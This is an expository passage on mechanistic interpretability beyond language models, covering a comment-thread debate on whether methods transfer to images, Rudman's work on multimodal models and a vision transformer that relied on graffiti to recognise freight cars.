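One commenter on Joseph's post thought it reasonable to study several kinds of model but objected to calling this crucial. The commenter thought mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain, so the main task was to show that it could work at all, just as engineers have to build one working fusion power plant before they can build them in many countries. The commenter also saw no reason why methods that succeeded on language would fail on images.

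Another commenter suspected that some discoveries would be easier to make with images. A network that generates impressive pictures can be far smaller than a comparably capable language model. Researchers also know that a network that compresses and reconstructs a picture should return the original, whereas nobody knows the ideal probabilities for the next token in a text. People who study language models tend to look for concepts they already have words for, which could make them overlook unfamiliar ones like the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1. Joseph replied that language might be the special case, because people have divided the world into words before a model learns from them.

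Later work gives some support to the first commenter's belief that methods would transfer. Sparse autoencoders and replacement models did work on images, although researchers had to adapt them. Activation patching was harder to transfer. To find out how GPT-2 keeps track of "Mary" and "John", researchers could swap the names, but it is less obvious how to change one fact about a photograph and leave everything else alone. In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman says researchers have explored multimodal models so little because they lack good ways to alter images, and presents a new method for altering them.

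Rudman also describes a fault that supports Joseph's argument. The image encoders of several multimodal models represented quite different geometric shapes in much the same way, and the models could fail almost completely when asked to count a shape's sides. Newer models may do better. But someone who studied only the language part of such a model could not have found the cause, because the image encoder lost the difference between the shapes before the language part received any information about them.

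Image networks have also provided some evidence on whether interpretability can be useful. Using the residual replacement model, researchers found that a vision transformer relied partly on graffiti to recognise freight cars, because the two often appear together in ImageNet. They used a circuit from one photograph per class to find such misleading features in seven classes, then removed them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network's ability to tell the real objects from pictures that contained only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904. Its overall accuracy hardly changed. An existing method scored higher, at 0.917, but it analyses all the training images in a class.
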